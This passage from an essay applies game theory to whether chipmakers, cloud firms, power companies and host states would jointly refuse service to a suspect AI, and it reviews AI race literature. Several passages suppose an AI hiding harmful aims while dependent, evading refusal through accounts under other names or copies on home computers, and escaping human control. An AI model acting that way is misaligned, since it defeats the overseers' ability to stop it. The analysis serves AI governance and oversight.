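# Refusing Service to a Suspect AI: Assurance Game or Prisoner's Dilemma?

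## What joint refusal means, and the games that could describe it

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. They depend on firms that make the chips, own the buildings and sell the electricity, and on states that allow all this on their territory. If one of these systems acted against human interests, or if people had reason to think that it would, these firms and states could stop supplying it. Joint refusal means that all the suppliers that matter withhold service from the same AI at the same time. The AI then cannot run for long unless it has learned to do without people.

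However, each supplier would decide for itself, and the AI (or whoever runs it) would be a paying customer. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard games that might describe this situation. Optimists about refusal see an assurance game, in which a supplier that fears the AI does best to refuse if it expects the others to refuse too. Pessimists see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each supplier does better by serving the AI whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if they all refused.

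### Who would have to refuse

A supplier here is any firm or state whose goods, services or permission the AI needs. Chipmakers could stop selling new processors and stop replacing old ones. Cloud firms, which own data centres and rent out computing time, could close the accounts the AI runs on and wipe the machines. Power companies could disconnect the sites. Host states, the countries where the hardware stands, could revoke permits, order other suppliers on their territory to stop or, as a last resort, send in the police.

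These refusals work at very different speeds. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. A chip embargo would therefore halt an AI's growth fairly soon but could leave it running for years on the chips it already has. A power cut would stop it when its backup generators ran out of fuel.

The same group describes the making of advanced GPUs as one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step has only a few key players, the steps take place in different parts of the world, and other organisations have found much of the knowledge hard to copy because engineers pass it on by apprenticeship. AI Impacts was asking whether an AI that killed everybody would also doom itself. It argued that such an AI would be gambling with its own survival unless it had first tested that it could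 run the whole chain alone. An AI facing refusal would depend on the same chain, but it would lose only the suppliers that chose to refuse, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would remove them all at once. The remaining suppliers may welcome the extra business.

Who has to take part depends on which suppliers can replace one another, and only suppliers of the same input can. One cloud firm's refusal achieves little if another has room for the work. But if an AI needs advanced chips and only a handful of firms can make them, refusal by those firms would be enough in time, whatever the power companies did. "All the suppliers that matter" can thus be a rather small group, consisting of everyone who can provide one input the AI cannot do without. How many people an AI would need once software and robots had taken over part of the work is a separate and contested question.

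### Why the AI is only suspect when the choice arises

Suppliers would have to decide whether to refuse service before anyone had proof that the AI meant harm. An AI that did mean harm would have good reason to hide it for as long as it depended on people. AI Impacts remarks that detecting whether a superintelligent AI is deceiving people about its aims seems much harder than detecting whether it is manufacturing semiconductors. Incidents would also be ambiguous. A break-in to another company's computers might come from a fault, a user's instructions or the system's own aims, and the firm running the system would have a strong motive to blame a fault.

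Waiting for certainty also carries risk. The most convincing proof would be a catastrophe or a loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. By then, refusal might have no effect.

Each supplier must choose whether to serve a suspect AI, a system that some parties have reason to think is acting, or will act, against human interests, though there is no proof that everyone accepts. A supplier's suspicion, *p*, is its own estimate of the probability that the AI is dangerous. A supplier whose suspicion is 5% thinks there is a 95% chance that refusing would turn away a harmless and possibly very useful customer, and any serious case for refusal has to account for that loss.

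### Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game and deadlock

Suppose two suppliers could each give the AI what it needs, and each chooses between serving and refusing without knowing the other's choice. Game theorists use a letter for a player's payoff in each of the four possible results. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the players either cooperate or defect. R is the reward each receives when both cooperate, P is the punishment when both defect, T is the temptation that a sole defector receives, and S is the "sucker" payoff of a sole cooperator. Here the suppliers cooperate with each other by refusing the AI, and a supplier that serves it defects. The payoffs to one supplier are as follows.

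| | The other supplier refuses | The other supplier serves |
|---|---|---|
| **This supplier serves** | T | P |
| **This supplier refuses** | R | S |

The order of the four payoffs, not their sizes, determines which game the suppliers are in. The next step is to find the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no supplier gains by changing its own choice alone.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to refusal | Best reply to service | Equilibria |
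|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Serve | Serve | Both serve |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | Refuse | Serve | Both refuse, or both serve |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Serve | Serve | Both serve |

In the prisoner's dilemma, T exceeds R and P exceeds S, so each supplier does better by serving whether or not the other serves. Both therefore serve and receive P, although each would have received the higher payoff R if both had refused. A promise to refuse does not help by itself, because each supplier gains by breaking it. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for serving, can make them keep it.

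In deadlock, both suppliers also serve, but both prefer this to joint refusal, so they have nothing to cooperate on. Suppliers in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to sign a binding agreement to refuse service, but suppliers in deadlock would not sign one.

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, requires only that R exceed both T and P and that P exceed S, though the table uses the usual order, with T above P. It has two equilibria, one in which both suppliers refuse and one in which both serve, because each does best to match what it expects the other to do. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they refuse. An agreement to refuse needs no penalties as long as each believes the other will keep it, since neither gains by breaking it alone.

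The hard part of joint refusal may be believing that the others will refuse too. *5.2 Co-ordinated contributions*, part of a text on managing common property from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example in which two fishermen each decide whether to send out one boat or two. If both send one, each receives 8, and if both send two, each receives 2. If only one of them sends two, he receives 6 and the other receives 1. Let *q* be the probability that the other fisherman sends one boat. Sending one is then worth 8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and sending two is worth 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Sending one is the better choice when *q* is above one third, so a fisherman can have reason to hold back even if he thinks the other probably won't.

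The FAO text points out that a fisherman can know that the other would prefer joint restraint and still send out two boats, because he fears that the other does not trust him. Similarly, two suppliers that are equally afraid of an AI could both end up serving it, each having mistaken the other's distrust for greed. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the better bet for a party with no idea what the other will do, and which equilibrium that is depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

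### Sen's isolation and assurance

Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces the name "stag hunt" to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about men hunting a deer. Each man knows that the hunt will succeed only if he keeps to his post, but he will go after a hare if one passes within reach. When providers consider jointly refusing service to a suspect AI, the hare corresponds to the AI's business.

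The term "assurance" goes back to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, opened with a section entitled "The isolation paradox and the assurance problem" and went on to discuss optimum savings and the discount rate, the rate at which a society marks down future benefits against present ones. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that Sen used the isolation and assurance games to study what discount rate was appropriate and which policies might bring about the right amount of saving. People might all be better off if everyone saved more for the future, yet each might decline to do so.

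Sen's isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, but if everyone defects, they all like the result less than general cooperation. The name "isolation" reflects that anyone who cooperates regardless is likely to be alone in doing so. In the assurance problem, by contrast, cooperating is a player's best choice if all the others cooperate, and only then. Each player therefore wants assurance that the others will cooperate, and defects without enough confidence that they will.

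Hammond describes the difference in a way that suits the case of many suppliers. Let γ be the share of players who cooperate. In both games, defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating whenever γ is below 1. The games differ only when everyone cooperates (γ = 1). Defecting then still has the higher payoff in the isolation paradox, but cooperating does in the assurance problem. With a very large number of players who each make a negligible difference, the assurance problem therefore requires the payoff from cooperating to jump upwards when the last player joins in.

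Some shared goods do jump in this way. The FAO text gives the example of protecting a breeding ground or an endangered species, where a single defector is enough to destroy the good. Joint refusal could work the same way. If any one supplier can keep the AI running, the whole benefit arrives only when the last supplier refuses. The text also describes a milder case, in which a project starts to bring benefits once a critical number of contributors have joined. That model would fit better if the AI needed several suppliers at once, for example because no single cloud firm had enough machines to run it at a dangerous scale. Refusal could then work even if a few suppliers kept serving the AI.

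### An example with invented numbers

Two suppliers are enough to show how the three games relate. The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real firm.

A supplier gains 10 from the AI's business if both serve and 30 if it alone serves. If it refuses it gains nothing. Should the AI turn out to be dangerous, and should anyone be serving it, a catastrophe follows with probability 0.5 and costs each supplier 1,000, whether or not that supplier was the one that served. If both refuse there is no catastrophe. A supplier whose suspicion is *p* therefore expects to lose *p* × 0.5 × 1,000, or 500*p*, whenever somebody serves. The four payoffs are:

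- T = 30 − 500*p*, when it alone serves
- R = 0, when both refuse
- P = 10 − 500*p*, when both serve
- S = −500*p*, when it alone refuses

Suppose the other supplier refuses. Serving then yields 30 − 500*p* and refusing yields 0, so the supplier does better to serve if *p* is below 6% and to refuse if it is above 6%. The supplier is pivotal in this case, meaning that its own choice changes the probability of catastrophe, so its fear of catastrophe can affect its decision.

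Suppose instead that the other supplier serves. Serving then yields 10 − 500*p* and refusing yields −500*p*, so serving is better by 10 at every value of *p*. By refusing, the supplier would lose the payment without removing the danger. Even a supplier certain that the AI was dangerous would expect −490 from serving and −500 from refusing.

Both suppliers serving is better for each of them than both refusing when 10 − 500*p* is above 0, that is, when *p* is below 2%, and both refusing is better when *p* is above 2%. The two thresholds separate the three games.

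| Suspicion | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 0 | 5 | −5 | Deadlock (below 2%) |
| 4% | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma (from 2% to 6%) |
| 10% | −20 | 0 | −40 | −50 | Assurance game (above 6%) |

At a suspicion of 1%, both suppliers serve the AI and neither would prefer joint refusal. At 4%, each would prefer that both stop, but each would keep serving even if the other stopped. At 10%, a supplier will refuse if it thinks the other is a little more than one-third likely to refuse, which is also the fishermen's threshold. But joint service remains an equilibrium at 10% and at every higher suspicion, so fear makes joint refusal possible in this example but not inevitable.

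### A dispute about quantities

Only one number changes between the rows of that table. The suppliers are no less greedy or more public-spirited, and the rules are the same. Heckathorn (1996), a sociologist who mapped the games that can arise in collective action, found a similar transition by changing a different number, which sets how much more later contributions to a shared good add than earlier ones. As that difference grows, the two outcomes that a player values most change places, and a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Skyrms makes a related complaint about Rousseau's story, which leaves out the value of a hare, the value of a share of the deer, and the chance that a faithful hunt succeeds.

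The optimist and the pessimist about joint refusal can therefore agree on how suppliers reason and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how large certain quantities are. The three that matter most are how much the supplier affects the danger, how strongly it suspects the AI, and how much it gains from serving it.

The example assumes the best case for joint refusal, in which it removes the danger altogether. Suppose that a third party would serve the AI in half the cases in which both suppliers refuse. R then falls from 0 to −250*p*, and the thresholds double to 4% and 12%. If the third party would always step in, R falls to −500*p*. Joint service then beats joint refusal by 10 at every level of suspicion, and the two suppliers are in deadlock even if both are sure that the AI is dangerous. Suppose instead that a second supplier adds to the danger, so that a dangerous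 AI brings catastrophe with probability 0.6 if both serve it and 0.5 if only one does. P becomes 10 − 600*p*, and above a suspicion of 10% the dilemma disappears, because a supplier does better to refuse whatever the other does.

Each supplier's suspicion is multiplied by the loss, so the 6% threshold depends on how large the loss is. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the thresholds would be 0.2% and 0.6%; with a loss of 100, they would be 20% and 60%. The two suppliers may also differ in their suspicion. If one puts the danger at 10% and the other at 4%, the second serves whatever the first does, and the first, expecting this, serves too. Joint refusal is an equilibrium here only if both are above 6%, and each would need some reason to believe that the other is, so evidence that persuades one supplier in private does little to bring it about.

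In the example, the 10 that each supplier earns when both serve sets the border between deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, and the 30 that a supplier earns by serving alone sets the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. If the 30 were 300, the prisoner's dilemma would extend from 2% to 60%. This sensitivity calls for care in applying models of the race to build advanced AI, which make up most of the published work. Their method of comparing payoffs carries over to suppliers, but the size of T may not. The winner of such a race might gain a lasting advantage over every rival, while a chipmaker or cloud firm that serves alone ordinarily gains a large customer.

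Rivalry between suppliers can also affect S, the payoff from refusing alone. Suppose that a supplier that refuses while its competitor serves loses a further 30 in market share. Neither threshold depends on S, so both stay the same, and at a suspicion of 10% the suppliers are still in an assurance game. But each must now think the other is more than two-thirds likely to refuse before refusing is worthwhile, up from one third.

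## The case that shared fear makes refusal an assurance game

Optimists about joint refusal build on the 6% threshold in the two-supplier example, above which a supplier does better to refuse if the other refuses. They argue that a catastrophe would strike the supplier that made it possible along with everyone else, so a supplier that takes the danger seriously does not want to be the only one serving the AI. It will refuse if it believes the others will.

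Most of the people who worked out this argument were considering whether states or firms should race to build more advanced AI. How much of it holds for a chipmaker or cloud firm deciding whether to refuse service depends on the details of that decision.

### The race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address people who want the US to beat China to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates of this race assume that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that they are reasons not to race.

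If ASI could overpower a nuclear state, a rival that was losing the race would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A state that lost control of its ASI would be at the mercy of something stronger than its own army, and progress fast enough to leave every rival behind would also leave little time to work out methods of control. Even a state that kept control would give enormous power to the few people who commanded the system, which Katzke and Futerman think liberal democracy might not survive. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the same features that make ASI such a large prize also make it dangerous.

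They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's argument requires the 2 to go to the state that races, because a state facing a racer is supposed to do better by racing too. (Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back. Holding back would then be best whatever the other state did, which is a different game from the one they describe.)

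With these payoffs, each state does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, and both states much prefer the one in which they hold back. Katzke and Futerman add that a state should race only if the probability that the other is holding back is below a threshold, and that this threshold falls as the gap in value between the two equilibria widens. With their numbers, the threshold is one ninth, or about 11%. They infer that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

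In an example from the same paper, the US is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, after which either China loses control or the US falls under China's power, outcomes the US regards as equally bad. A state that cares above all about its own survival will build, since it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% risk. Katzke and Futerman reply that both states would still rather nobody built ASI, so a state that believes the other will hold back will do the same. That is correct, but on these figures the US would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too, compared with 11% in the payoff table.

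Rivals might come to trust each other that much through a commitment device, which changes the payoffs. A state that has publicly promised to hold back, for instance, loses credibility if it breaks its word. Katzke and Futerman think that no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They hope instead for verification, which leaves the payoffs alone but lets each state see that the other is keeping the agreement. They also suggest that two states could trust each other simply by showing that they were reliably rational. This seems too quick, because racing is a rational reply to a state that one expects to race. Two rational states can still end up in the bad equilibrium, as the two fishermen can when each suspects that the other distrusts him.

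### Building bombs, firing them and setting the sky on fire

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reaches the same conclusion using the example of nuclear weapons. In the example, a country loses 1 by building them but can take 2 from a rival that doesn't build them. If both build, each loses 1 and takes nothing. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma.

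Firing the weapons is a different game. Suppose each country could retaliate after an attack, though the attack would weaken its retaliation. A country that strikes a peaceful rival loses 2, a country that holds fire while its rival strikes loses 5, and each loses 4 if both strike. Each country would rather hold fire if it expects its rival to do the same, but would rather strike if it expects an attack. The last column of the table below comes from the payoffs by the same calculation as for the fishermen.

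| Case | T | R | P | S | Game | How likely the other's restraint must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to ASI, Katzke and Futerman | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game | 11% |
| Building nuclear weapons, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| Firing nuclear weapons, same essay | −2 | 0 | −4 | −5 | Assurance game | 33% |
| Serving a suspect AI, two-supplier example at 10% suspicion | −20 | 0 | −40 | −50 | Assurance game | 33% |

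The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. He concluded that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

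The essay compares the AI race to an older fear, that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Physicists calculated before the test that the chance was small. If the chance had been large enough, a country that expected its enemy not to build the bomb would not have wanted to build one either.

Let *d* be the chance that the winner of the race loses control of its AI, W the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, and D the size of the loss if control fails. A country that races alone expects (1 − *d*)W − *d*D, and it gets 0 if nobody races. It therefore prefers joint restraint to racing alone whenever *d* is above W/(W + D). If the loss is as large as the prize, the threshold is 50%, which is about where Ash puts it. If the loss is nine times the prize, which the author calls fairly conservative, the threshold is 10%. If the loss is ninety-nine times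 the prize, which the author calls plausible, the threshold is 1%.

The essay is right that Ash's main fear, losing the race, cannot turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because this formula does not include how bad losing would be. But how bad losing would be does affect how much trust the two countries need. Suppose that the loss from a disaster is nine times the prize and *d* is 20%. The essay's payoffs then imply that a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing the race were twice as bad as winning it is good, rather than equally bad, the figure would be 55%.

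In a related argument for AI Impacts, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) says that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, with moving the discussion from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma.

### Authors who write about refusal itself

These works all concern the decision to build AI. Work on withholding service from an AI deals more with how to do it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) comes closest to discussing joint refusal. To stop a rogue AI from spreading and gathering resources, it suggests strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and online work platforms, and publicity campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with the AI. It also mentions shutting down a data centre that runs such an AI, and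 warns that finding many copies on home computers might be impossible.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cloud firms could refuse service today by suspending accounts, rationing chips or declining to run unlicensed models. The main weakness is that customers can move to a country with looser rules or use their own machines.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) discusses AI firms that refuse human customers. Those customers may find a less scrupulous provider, perhaps in an adversary nation, but the paper suggests that even adversary nations may agree to restrict terrorists. Among the works on refusal, this comes closest to the optimists' claim that a shared fear can lead rivals to refuse the same customer.

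Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system of technical and legal controls on chips that would prevent anyone from training dangerously powerful AI. Their proposal would withhold computing from a whole class of projects, so it is closer to an agreement to stop racing than to a refusal to serve one suspect AI.

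Applying the assurance game to suppliers thus extends the argument of Katzke and Futerman and the LessWrong essay, strengthening some parts of it and weakening others.

### Why refusing one AI costs less than giving up AI

A cloud firm that refuses one AI loses only one customer, and a country that refuses to host one AI can still use competing AIs. People who relied on the suspect AI will presumably switch to its competitors, which will then need more chips and data centres, so suppliers may recover some of the business they refused. By contrast, a state that gives up ASI loses everything ASI might have brought it, and an AI developer that stops building may have no business left.

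In the two-supplier example, the payments of 10 and 30 should then be reduced by what the supplier could earn from its next-best customer. If it can recover half of each payment this way, its gains fall to 5 and 15, and the thresholds that separate the three games fall from 2% and 6% to 1% and 3%. At a suspicion of 10%, a supplier will now refuse if it thinks the other is more than 12.5% likely to refuse, down from 33%. The suppliers therefore need less fear to be in an assurance game, and less trust in each other for both to refuse.

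This holds only if there are other AI systems that the suppliers do not suspect. If the evidence against one system pointed to a fault in how all developers train their systems, a supplier could hardly refuse that system and serve the rest. Refusing them all would come close to giving up AI, which would cost more. The saving would also be smaller if the suspect AI were much more capable than its rivals.

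Refusing alone is also less dangerous for a supplier than for a state in a race. In Ash's scenario, a country that holds back by mistake discovers its error too late to do anything about it. A cloud firm that refuses an AI and then learns that its competitor is serving the AI can reopen the account. If it finds out after a tenth of the time, it loses 1 in the example instead of 10, and the trust it needs at 10% suspicion falls from 33% to under 5%. But because refusal is so easy to reverse, a false rumour that one supplier has resumed service might be enough to bring the others back.

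Penalties also work better for suppliers than Katzke and Futerman think they would for states. If the other supplier serves the AI, a supplier gains only the payment of 10 by serving it too. A fine of 11 for serving would therefore make refusal the best choice whatever the other supplier did, both at 10% suspicion, where the suppliers are in an assurance game, and at 4%, where they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary contract or regulation could impose a penalty of that relative size on a firm. Such a penalty would do little to stop a state that served the AI in the hope of military supremacy, and Katzke and Futerman's doubts about commitment still apply to such a state.

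Verification carries over less well. Katzke and Futerman expect it to succeed because an ASI project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. They consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, since civilian and military systems look nearly alike and both will be in wide use. A suspect AI already on the market is closer to this second case. A competitor might notice a large delivery of new chips but could easily miss an account the AI had opened under another name.

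Joint refusal also achieves less than joint restraint in a race, because restraint keeps ASI from being built, whereas a suspect AI already exists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several copies of an AI may be running across different organisations and countries, and that stopping one stops the others only if they depend on it or can be interrupted as well. If joint refusal removed only half of the danger, the thresholds would double, which would cancel the effect of halving the gains and put the border of the assurance game back at 6%.

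### A danger to the supplier in particular

In the example, a supplier loses the same amount in a catastrophe whether or not it served the AI. In practice, serving may bring further dangers. The AI runs on the supplier's machines, so an attack might begin there, and courts and the public would probably blame the supplier for any harm. Suppose that if the AI proves dangerous, each supplier that served it loses a further 200, even if there is no catastrophe. P becomes 10 − 700*p* while S stays at −500*p*, so above a suspicion of 5% a supplier does better to refuse whether or not the other refuses, and it no longer needs to trust the other. A fairly small private loss can therefore make refusal the better choice even when the other supplier serves, which an enormous shared loss cannot do. An optimist should perhaps rely on private losses more than the race writers do.

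The figure of 200 is invented, like the others. The real one could be small for a while, because an AI that still needs its suppliers has good reason to treat them well, even if it intends to harm them later.

### When the fear is weak or unequal

The main objection is that some or all suppliers may not be afraid enough. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing eventually becomes an assurance game because everyone can see the damage and the prize shrinks for anyone who continues. The essay argues that AGI offers no such warning, since the prize does not shrink with use and rivals cannot easily see each other's failures. The prize does not have to be real, as long as the people who decide believe in it. But the essay concedes that if racers came to expect to lose control of what they built,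 the game would begin to collapse into a stag hunt.

Other writers accept that the danger is grave and still expect a race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls the race irrational for all participants, because the winner faces the same risk of losing control as everyone else, yet treats it as the equilibrium. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms and find a critical market size above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Both papers show that joint restraint can be better than joint recklessness (R above P) without being better than acting alone (R above T), and this applies to suppliers as much as to racers. The optimists' case requires R to be above T, which general alarm does not guarantee.

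*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the basis of the argument with a model in which waiting does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the disaster does not affect a player's decision to deploy. For a supplier, this corresponds to the case where someone else will certainly serve the AI, and the optimists cannot then rebut the objection by appealing to shared fear.

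Unequal fear may be the harder problem in practice. Suspicion depends on evidence, and suppliers in rival countries may read the same incident differently. *Infinite Potential*, from the US research organisation RAND, reports on a "Day After AGI" exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. A country that suspected a rival government of being behind the attack would have little reason to trust that government's promise to refuse service.

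Optimists can reply that the fear required is modest and that some of the people in charge already profess it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. The paper concludes that, by these leaders' own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible, at least in game-theoretic terms. This is weak evidence about suppliers, because these men run firms that build AI, few of the suppliers are among them, and they were speaking of AI in general. They also kept building it, perhaps because their fear was too weak to count, but players who distrust one another in an assurance game would also keep building.

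The optimists' case is stronger when refusal means giving up less. With the original gains, two suppliers that put the danger at 10% and 4% could not sustain joint refusal. With the gains halved, the assurance game begins at 3%, so joint refusal becomes an equilibrium for this pair. To refuse, the supplier at 4% still needs to think the other at least 50% likely to do the same, while the supplier at 10% needs only 12.5%. The less frightened supplier therefore has to be the more trusting one, which may be a lot to ask.

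Suspicion of one AI can also rest on that AI's own record. Suppliers could examine the logs of a break-in and show them to each other, whereas racers argue about systems that nobody has built yet. *Why AGI is not like climate change* lists shared evidence that powerful models fail in unintended ways as one thing that could change the game.

None of this helps much with a supplier that has seen the evidence and still puts the danger at 0.5%. Even with the gains halved, it expects to make 12.5 by serving alone. Only a penalty or a much larger feared loss would make it refuse.

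## The case that rivalry makes refusal a prisoner's dilemma

Pessimists think that many suppliers will have little fear of the AI, and that rivalry will keep even frightened suppliers serving it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only financial and physical constraints. Joint refusal would be a physical constraint, but many of the firms and states that would have to impose it are competing in one of these races.

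### RAND's two worlds

Two RAND papers formalize the pessimists' case as a game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, such as the US and China, that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at a faster pace that neglects safety. They choose at the same time and with the same information, and one of them is certain to develop AGI first.

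The winner receives A and the other country receives B, the value of using a technology that its rival developed. If both countries move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) in expectation, whatever its rival does. Call this gain G. Measured from the average of A and B, the payoffs are:

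| | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **This country accelerates** | T = G − *c* | P = −*c* |
| **This country keeps to the baseline** | R = 0 | S = −G − *c* |

The cost *c* affects a country's choice only if its rival is holding back, because otherwise the country bears it anyway. If G is larger than *c*, accelerating is always better and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than G, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoffs of an assurance game.

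Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 25%, so that G is 20. If the cost *c* is 10, each country accelerates. If it is 30, both can hold back, but only if each thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. In general, that probability must exceed G divided by *c*, so a country that thinks its rival equally likely to hold back or accelerate does better by holding back only if the cost is more than twice the gain.

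The paper is thus less pessimistic than its title suggests. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. But they find that, in every version of the game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

In a repeated version, the countries choose a pace in each round and earn interim returns until AGI arrives. Joint restraint can then survive even if G is larger than *c*, provided that a steady pace yields higher interim returns than accelerating alone. With a gain G of 20, a cost *c* of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a steady pace has to yield only about 1.1 more per round. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 10 more.

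This way out does little for suppliers, since a cloud firm earns money every month it serves the AI and nothing from it while it refuses. The longer the catastrophe takes to arrive, the more revenue a refusing firm gives up.

Another difference favours the pessimists. In this model, one of the two countries always gets AGI, so they lose nothing by both holding back, and both always prefer that to both accelerating. Suppliers that refuse together give up income, so if their suspicion is low they may be in deadlock, where each prefers that both serve the AI. But a firm usually has less to gain by serving an AI than a country has by winning the race.

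### Sabotage as an equilibrium

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the US and China. In the one-shot game, mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes, and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

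Only Root's last version can produce conditions for the two countries to cooperate on non-proliferation. It does so by including existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (an AI having aims its makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. This matches the optimists' view that enough fear can change the game. Root's result on repeated play is harder to reconcile with Abraham and colleagues' finding that repeated play can support restraint.

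Sabotaging a rival's AI is different from refusing it service, but both can stop it from running. A state in Root's game has a reason to want its rival's AI switched off whether or not the AI is dangerous. If Beijing called on all suppliers to refuse an American AI, Washington would have to judge whether the call was a sincere warning or an attempt at sabotage, and Beijing would have the same problem with a warning from Washington. Even a sincere warning might therefore do little to raise the other side's suspicion of its own AI.

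### Choosing once everyone is already serving

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan objects that Abraham and colleagues model the time before the race begins, when each side can still decide whether to join. He argues that once the race is under way, each side has to assume its opponent will accelerate.

In Tan's model, the first country to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and that country wins a prize V, while the second country gets almost nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both countries lose D. Going first is better than going second whenever πV is larger than I, because a country suffers the loss D whether it goes first or second. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if πV is larger than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy even though they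 expect to lose.

Suppose that I is 10, D is 1,000 and the AGI is 80% likely to be safe. Going first beats going second if the prize is above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is above 262.5. If D rises to 10,000, the first threshold stays at 12.5 and the second rises to 2,512.5. A larger catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive, because a country that holds fire survives as long as it can credibly threaten to retaliate.

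Suppliers will probably be closer to Tan's starting point than to that of Abraham and colleagues. A suspect AI already has suppliers, so refusing means doing something different from everyone else. Each supplier will expect the others to keep supplying it until it learns otherwise.

But Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway, so the result does not rule out the equilibrium in which both suppliers refuse. Unlike Tan's racers, a chipmaker with no competitor, or a cloud firm that can see its competitors close the AI's accounts, does not have to make that assumption.

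Tan also describes how fear can become a reason to go first. A country or company that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's will expect a lower risk of catastrophe if it wins. He calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the chances of a safe AGI under each winner, so it grows with the size of the disaster.

The same could happen to a cloud firm that trusts its own monitoring, even if that trust is justified. Suppose that the AI will move to a competitor if the firm refuses, and that a dangerous AI causes a catastrophe with probability 0.4 on the firm's machines and 0.5 on the competitor's. Serving alone is better than refusing by 30 + 100*p*, which is 40 at a suspicion of 10% and 80 at a suspicion of 50%. The firm therefore has more reason to keep the account as its fear of the AI grows.

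### Firms that lose the customer

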